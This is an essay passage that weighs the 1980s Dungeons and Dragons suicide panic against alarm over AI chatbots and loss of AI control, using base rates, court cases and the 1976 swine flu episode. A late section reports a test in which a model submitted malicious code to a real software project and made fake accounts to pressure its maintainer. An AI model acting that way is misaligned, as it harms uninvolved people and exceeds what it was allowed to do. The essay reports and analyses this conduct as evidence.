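The sociologist David Garland has described calling a worry "merely" a moral panic as a familiar move in public debate, and he sees why people find it useful when the media so often exaggerate. Watters is more critical of it in *Moral Panic, Moral Imagination* (2026). She writes that the phrase makes anyone with a moral objection to a technology look hysterical and unscientific, and she wonders how people who use it would dismiss Pope Leo XIV's 40,000-word encyclical, which discusses what AI does to workers.

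In his introduction to the 2002 edition of *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*, Cohen cautioned that calling something a moral panic does not imply that the thing doesn't exist or that the reaction to it is pure fantasy. The mods and rockers did fight at the seaside. He told an interviewer for Vice's *Mods, Rockers, Folk Devils, Deviants* that he objected to a reaction "out of proportion to the original events".

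Calling a reaction disproportionate requires knowing roughly how large the harm is. Picardo (2026), in *AI and the anatomy of a moral panic*, applies Cohen's model to the alarm about AI in schools but concedes that nobody yet knows the true size of the harm. If so, nobody yet knows whether the alarm is a panic, and using the word as evidence that AI is safe assumes what is in dispute. A danger can also be real even when the public responds to it foolishly. *The Satanic Panic Found a Chat Window* takes this position on AI companions and complains that a panic usually "finds the wrong handle".

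Truthdig's *Where's a Moral Panic When You Need One?* (2025) goes further and argues that alarm about chatbots is warranted. Its writer grew up hearing that rock albums hid messages urging suicide. Listeners supposedly had to buy the record and play it backwards to hear them, whereas a chatbot answers each user directly. The writer discusses transcripts of Adam Raine's conversations with ChatGPT and says the chatbot helped the boy plan his death and hide his distress. The writer also thinks the satanic panic was really about other things, including the guilt of working parents who left their children with strangers.

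The article's comparison with records is stronger than its other half, the claim that music and television at least gave young people something worth having while chatbots offer almost nothing. That claim is hard to reconcile with a survey in which some young people said chatbots had helped their mental health. A few terrible cases can show how a product might contribute to a death, if the records themselves are examined closely, but they cannot show how common the harm is, any more than BADD's list could.

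### What a track record can still contribute

One good reply from defenders of the parallel is that track records matter when there is little other evidence. In the invented example, someone with no direct evidence would be left with an estimate of about 30 percent, based entirely on the list of past alarms. This is reasonable as long as the list is fair and its cases resemble the new one. The record of failed doomsday prophecies has a particular weakness here, because nobody would have survived to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so the record could only contain failed ones.

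Another reply is that sceptics have a theory of how panics arise, which is stronger support than a list of examples. Orben argues that panics recur because of the incentives of politicians and scientists. The Center for Data Innovation (2023), a technology policy think tank, describes a four-stage "tech panic cycle" that it traces through the printing press, the phonograph and early cinema. It argues that many alarmists have a reason to exaggerate because alarm attracts funding, and it advises governments to hold off on regulation aimed at generative AI.

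A theory like this justifies giving less weight to alarm as such. But it can't show that a particular danger is unreal unless it predicts which alarms are false, and people have incentives to exaggerate real dangers too. There is also a rival theory about missed alarms. Hansen and Tickner cite leaked documents and other evidence that some companies recruited reputable scientists to cast doubt on risks from their products, whether or not the risks were real.

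The third reply is that false alarms have victims. The American Institute for Economic Research argues that the worst results come when a panic reaches the criminal courts, and the Kellers' 21 years in prison support this. This is a strong reason to respond carefully to an alarm, but it isn't evidence about whether the danger exists.

### The costs of being wrong

One of the four false alarms among the 88 shows that these two questions can have different answers. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of swine flu, and one died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. The experts he had called in supported him unanimously, and many of them felt it was "better to be safe than sorry". About 40 million people were vaccinated. By mid-December officials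 had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, six of them fatal, and the disease was more common among vaccinated people. The government suspended the programme, and the flu never came back.

The flu pandemic of 1957 killed about 70,000 people in the United States and cost the country about 7 billion dollars. Ford's vaccination budget was about 2 percent of that sum. Counting only money, and assuming the vaccine would have prevented the entire loss, the programme was worth funding if the chance of a similar pandemic was above 2 percent. Hansen and Tickner doubt that the programme was an overreaction given what scientists knew at the time. The size of the possible loss lowered the degree of certainty Ford needed before acting, but it did not make a pandemic more likely.

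The same reasoning limits how much the Dungeons and Dragons panic should affect decisions about AI. If a precaution is worth taking at any probability above 2 percent, it is worth taking whether the estimate is 30 percent or 27. The panic would change the decision only for someone whose threshold lay between 27 and 30 percent.

This way of thinking can go wrong when people imagine a loss so large that the slightest chance of it would justify almost anything. A supporter of BADD could have said that banning a game is a small sacrifice to save a child's life, and would have overlooked the pupils whom schools punished for playing it. People also have to weigh the harm a precaution does and consider less harmful alternatives. In 1976 one member of the government's advisory committee suggested making the swine flu vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. That would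 have spared people the side effects when no epidemic came, but the director of the Center for Disease Control feared that distribution would then take too long, and the committee never properly debated the idea.

The European Environment Agency points out that prevention usually has a clear and immediate cost, while the harm from doing nothing tends to come later and to fall on people who are harder to identify. This encourages governments to wait. But Mazur notes that regulators who act on a false warning waste money, frighten people needlessly and lose credibility, which leaves them less able to deal with the next risk.

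## How the evidence compares, then and now

Past alarms are weak evidence about whether a new one is justified, so each has to be judged mainly on its own evidence. For the game, chatbots and advanced AI, one can ask how the supposed harm would occur, whether it happens more often than its rate in the whole population (the base rate) would predict, and who is raising the alarm. The campaigners against Dungeons and Dragons never compared their cases with the base rate.

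### Deaths among players

One of the better replies to *60 Minutes* came from David Trampier, who had illustrated some of the early rule books. Retroist's *Dungeons & Dragons Saves Lives* reprints the letter he sent to the newspaper in Lake Geneva, Wisconsin, where TSR had its offices. He took his figures from the broadcast. About 3 million of America's 40 million teenagers played the game, which is 7.5 percent, and 5,000 teenagers had died by suicide in the past year. If playing made no difference, 7.5 percent of those 5,000, or 375, would have been players. The critics had named 12. (Trampier counted all 12 as suicides, although Bradley's question to Gygax had lumped murders and suicides together.)

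A harmless pastime with 3 million teenage players would have had far more deaths of this kind in a single year than the campaigners cited. Their argument that so many deaths with one thing in common must have a common cause therefore fails.

Trampier's figures don't support his further conclusion that the game saves lives, which he based on a calculation that players killed themselves 96 percent less often than other teenagers. The 12 cases were only those the critics had noticed, and nobody had checked whether the other 4,988 teenagers played. If players killed themselves at the ordinary rate, the critics had found about 3 percent of those deaths. If the game had raised the risk by a fifth, 450 players would have died, and the critics might still have found 12. James Zimring, a pathologist at the University of Virginia, makes the same mistake. *Dungeons & Dragons and Burgers* (Kelly, 2022)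 reports that Zimring compared 28 murders and suicides over about five years with some 360 expected suicides a year, and called the game "if anything, protective".

Waldron writes that BADD and its allies recorded 128 suicide attempts by players between 1979 and 1988, when one would have expected at least 1,060 suicides. He does not say what share of young people he took to be players, but his figures imply 2 percent. He uses a rate of 5,300 youth suicides a year, which gives 53,000 over ten years, and 1,060 is exactly 2 percent of that. The *60 Minutes* share of 7.5 percent would give 3,975 expected suicides. Two percent may be a fair average for a decade that began when few people knew the game, or it may be a cautious guess.

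The figure of 128 is no more reliable. Suicide attempts are far more common than deaths, so the two numbers don't measure the same thing, and Waldron himself says that many entries were unsourced clippings, often about the same incident. Pulling's book gave 125 deaths by 1987, but Stackpole (1989) says in *Game Hysteria and the Truth* that roughly half of these were murders. Each of these corrections further weakens the campaigners' case, but the list is still not a full count of players who died, so it can't support Waldron's conclusion that players killed themselves less often than other young people. Waldron credits that finding to bodies such as the American Association of Suicidology. Stackpole, who wrote much closer to the events, says only that the association had no evidence of games causing suicides.

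A better test would take a fair sample of suicidal teenagers and compare the share who played with the share among similar teenagers who were not suicidal. The closest study Stackpole could cite was by S. Kenneth Schonberg of the Albert Einstein College of Medicine in New York, and covered more than 700 adolescents who had attempted suicide. None of the cases pointed to a role-playing game as the reason. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show how many of them played. If 7.5 percent did, that would be about 50 adolescents.

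Other researchers gave questionnaires to living players. *Personalities of players of Dungeons and Dragons* (Carter and Lester, 1998) compared 20 men who played with male undergraduates. Average depression scores were nearly the same, at 6.70 for the players and 6.15 for the students. On the single question about suicidal thoughts, the players averaged 0.35 and the students 0.18, a difference too small to be statistically significant with so few players. The study is also too small to show that players were no more suicidal than anyone else, though people often cite it as proof of that. A rough 95 percent interval for the difference runs from just below zero to about 0.38, so the data are consistent with both no difference and players scoring about twice as high. Waldron says that most of the other studies also found no significant difference, or found that players scored lower on measures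 such as depression and alienation. Together, the studies make a large effect unlikely.

### Deaths among chatbot users

Chatbots have far more users than the game ever had players, so the same calculation gives much larger numbers. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) puts ChatGPT's users at 800 million in October 2025. At 10 suicides per 100,000 people a year, a round figure close to the world average, 80,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. A Common Sense Media study cited in Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides linked to AI chatbots* (2026) found that 72 percent of US teenagers had tried an AI companion by July 2025. If companions made no difference, about 72 percent of the teenagers who die by suicide would have tried one.

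A list of users who died, or who killed other people, therefore proves as little as BADD's list did. JURIST says that mass shootings have been "linked" to Character.AI, and gives the example of a fifteen-year-old with a Character.AI account who killed two people at a Wisconsin school in 2024. Campaigners in the 1980s connected Dungeons and Dragons to murders in the same way.

In October 2025, OpenAI published an estimate that about 1.2 million of its 800 million users, or 0.15 percent, had conversations each week that showed signs of suicidal planning or intent. This is a count of people in distress, many of whom were presumably in distress before they opened the program, and some may have got help from it. The figure matters more because it shows that OpenAI can detect when a particular user may be in danger. TSR sold boxes of books and didn't know who was reading them.

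Controlled studies can help separate what a chatbot does from the troubles people bring to it, though so far they have measured milder outcomes than suicide. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks and randomly varied whether they typed or talked and what they discussed. People who used it more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less social. But participants chose how long to use it, so lonelier people may simply have used it more. Every group used the chatbot, so the study cannot show how they would have fared without one.

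A trial with the opposite emphasis, *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz and colleagues, 2025), tested a program called Therabot on 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders. Those who got the program improved more over four weeks than those on a waiting list. Clinicians had helped to build Therabot and staff monitored the conversations, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of a romantic character on a phone. Neither trial could have detected an effect on suicide, because at the rate used above, fewer than 0.01 suicides would be expected among 981 people in four weeks.

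### What happened in particular cases

Showing that a product contributed to one person's death requires a credible mechanism and evidence that the mechanism operated in that case.

Leaving curses aside, critics of the game had two main theories. One was that it numbed players to violence. The other was that players identified with their characters so closely that a character's death could be devastating, as a former player at the University of Arkansas told Witt for *Fantasy Game Turns Into Deadly Reality* (1985). The second theory isn't absurd, since TSR's own 1983 book for beginners had half a page of warnings titled "Players are not characters!" But the critics could not show that either effect had occurred in the cases they cited. When Darren Molitor appealed his conviction, the Missouri appeals court upheld the decision to exclude expert testimony about the game, partly because his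 lawyers had offered nothing to show that the game had desensitized him.

The most thorough civil test was a Kentucky lawsuit. Sheila Watters sued TSR after her son Johnny Burnett, who had played for years, died by suicide in 1987. In 1989 a federal district court ruled that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the claim. The Sixth Circuit also ruled for TSR in *Watters v. TSR, Inc* (1990), but it left the free-speech question open and relied on Kentucky negligence law, under which a company is at fault only if it could have foreseen the injury. Johnny had never caused his mother any problems, and the judges saw no reason to think that TSR could have foreseen his death if she could not.

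Unlike Pulling's two suits, the suit by Burnett's mother got far enough for the judges to ask for evidence. To show that the game was dangerous, she offered only a sentence in her affidavit saying that she had since read about it in the local paper and other publications, so her proof was the press alarm itself. The judges also wrote that they had no way of knowing whether the boy would have lived if he had never played.

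Sewell Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in October 2024. In its defense, the company cited the litigation over Dungeons and Dragons and a failed suit against the singer Ozzy Osbourne, whose song "Suicide Solution" a boy's parents had blamed for his death. According to *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?* (Calvert, 2025), the company's main arguments were that courts had consistently dismissed claims that blamed speech for a suicide, that users had a right to receive what the chatbots wrote, and that a service made of words and ideas was not a product. "The medium makes no difference," its lawyer wrote, as quoted in Courthouse News' *Florida judge rules AI chatbots not protected by First Amendment* (2025).

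Judge Anne Conway disagreed, for the time being. Her order of 21 May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025) let most of the case go ahead. At that stage a judge has to treat the plaintiff's allegations as true, so the order is not a finding that the chatbot caused Setzer's death. Conway cited both rulings on Burnett's death. The company had compared its chatbots to games and other protected media, but she thought it had not explained how they were alike in the ways that matter. She left open whether the output was speech, writing that she was "not prepared to hold" that it was, so the Courthouse News headline overstates her ruling.

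The other dispute was whether the app counted as a product. The Dispatch's *AI Chatbots and Product Liability, Explained* (2025) explains that if it did, the company could be liable for harm from a defect even if it had been careful. The appeals court in Burnett's case had found no court that applied this rule to words or pictures. Conway likewise did not apply it to the ideas and expressions in the conversations, but she treated the app as a product where the claims were about its design. Garcia had complained about design choices that seem to have no equivalent in a rule book: the app did not check users' ages, gave characters human mannerisms such as stuttering, and did not let users filter out indecent content.

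The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, backed the company's request for an immediate appeal. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls Conway's analysis cursory and argues that the Constitution must protect AI output as it protects expression made with any other tool. The worry is reasonable because the alleged harm reached Setzer through words, whatever the faults in the design. Before any trial, Character Technologies and Google, also a defendant, agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle this case and several others. According to Nolan, they did not disclose the terms, and the filings contain no admission of liability. Companies sometimes settle weak claims to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial, so the settlement is poor evidence that the chatbot was to blame. The outcome still differs from TSR's, since TSR won its case.

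The greatest difference from the 1980s is that conversations with chatbots are recorded. There was no record of the game in which a teacher had supposedly cursed Irving Pulling, only his family's word against his classmates'. Setzer's messages survive, and they show that he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts. In the last exchange, which Conway quotes, he asked what the character would say if he could come home right now, and it replied "please do my sweet king". He died soon afterwards. The judges in Kentucky thought Burnett's death unforeseeable because nobody had known he was in danger. That reasoning is much weaker when a user has told the chatbot about the danger.

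Records can also help the defence, because they expose selective quotation. ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*, for example, omits the chatbot's line telling Setzer not to consider suicide. Setzer also had other troubles. A therapist had diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and his parents had taken away his phone five days before he died. The messages show what he read, but not what he would have done without them. Outsiders also depend on what companies release. Garcia (2025) told a Senate committee that Character Technologies was withholding messages from the end of her son's life as "trade secrets".

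### Misconduct in tests of advanced AI

Loss of control over AI has no base rate, because it has never happened. The evidence consists of arguments about what more capable systems might do and examples of less serious misbehavior by current ones.

The UK government's AI Security Institute describes one such misdeed in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). During a test that July, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. When its researchers replayed the scenario and told the model the target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked no less often. The original test ran with internet access and without the usual cybersecurity safeguards, so it is weak evidence of how often ordinary users would see such conduct.

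The feared catastrophe would take more than misconduct in a test, since a system would also have to do damage on a vast scale and keep going while people tried to stop it. Still, researchers saw a model act against a real person's interests and could rerun the situation with one detail changed, while BADD had no comparable evidence.

In October 2026, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed a risk report by Anthropic. The company had said that, as of July, there was little risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting on aims their makers did not intend. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR's assessment is reassuring about the models of mid-2026, but much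 less so about later ones, because companies are working to remove the limits on which it depends.

### Who raises the alarm

Activists and bereaved parents led the campaign against the game, and TSR called their charges groundless. Its spokesman, Dieter Sturm, told Witt that critics were making the game a scapegoat for teenage suicide. He said that some players would be expected to kill themselves, "but they might also play football". Sturm had a product to defend, but he understood better than the campaigners did that some suicides would be expected in any large group of teenagers.

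Bereaved parents are prominent in the alarm about chatbots too, along with law firms that specialize in such suits and have an interest in winning them. But some of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI denies that its product was responsible for Adam Raine's death, yet it published the figures on suicidal users and has acknowledged that its systems sometimes "did not behave as intended in sensitive situations". Character.AI was rated for ages 12 and over until August 2024. In October 2025 it announced that it would bar everyone under 18 from open-ended chats. Nolan points out that the ban may also protect the company from further lawsuits, so it is not an admission of fault.

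Some warnings about loss of control come from the people who build the systems, and a warning about one's own product ordinarily deserves more weight than a competitor's complaint. Hammer and others argue instead that the companies gain from fear. Anthropic warns about what future models might do and says that the risk from its present ones is low. Both messages could be sincere, or they could suit a company that wants customers to trust it.

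The institute and METR are more useful sources because neither sells the models. Groups that study a danger may have their own reasons to exaggerate it, but METR agreed that the present risk was probably low.
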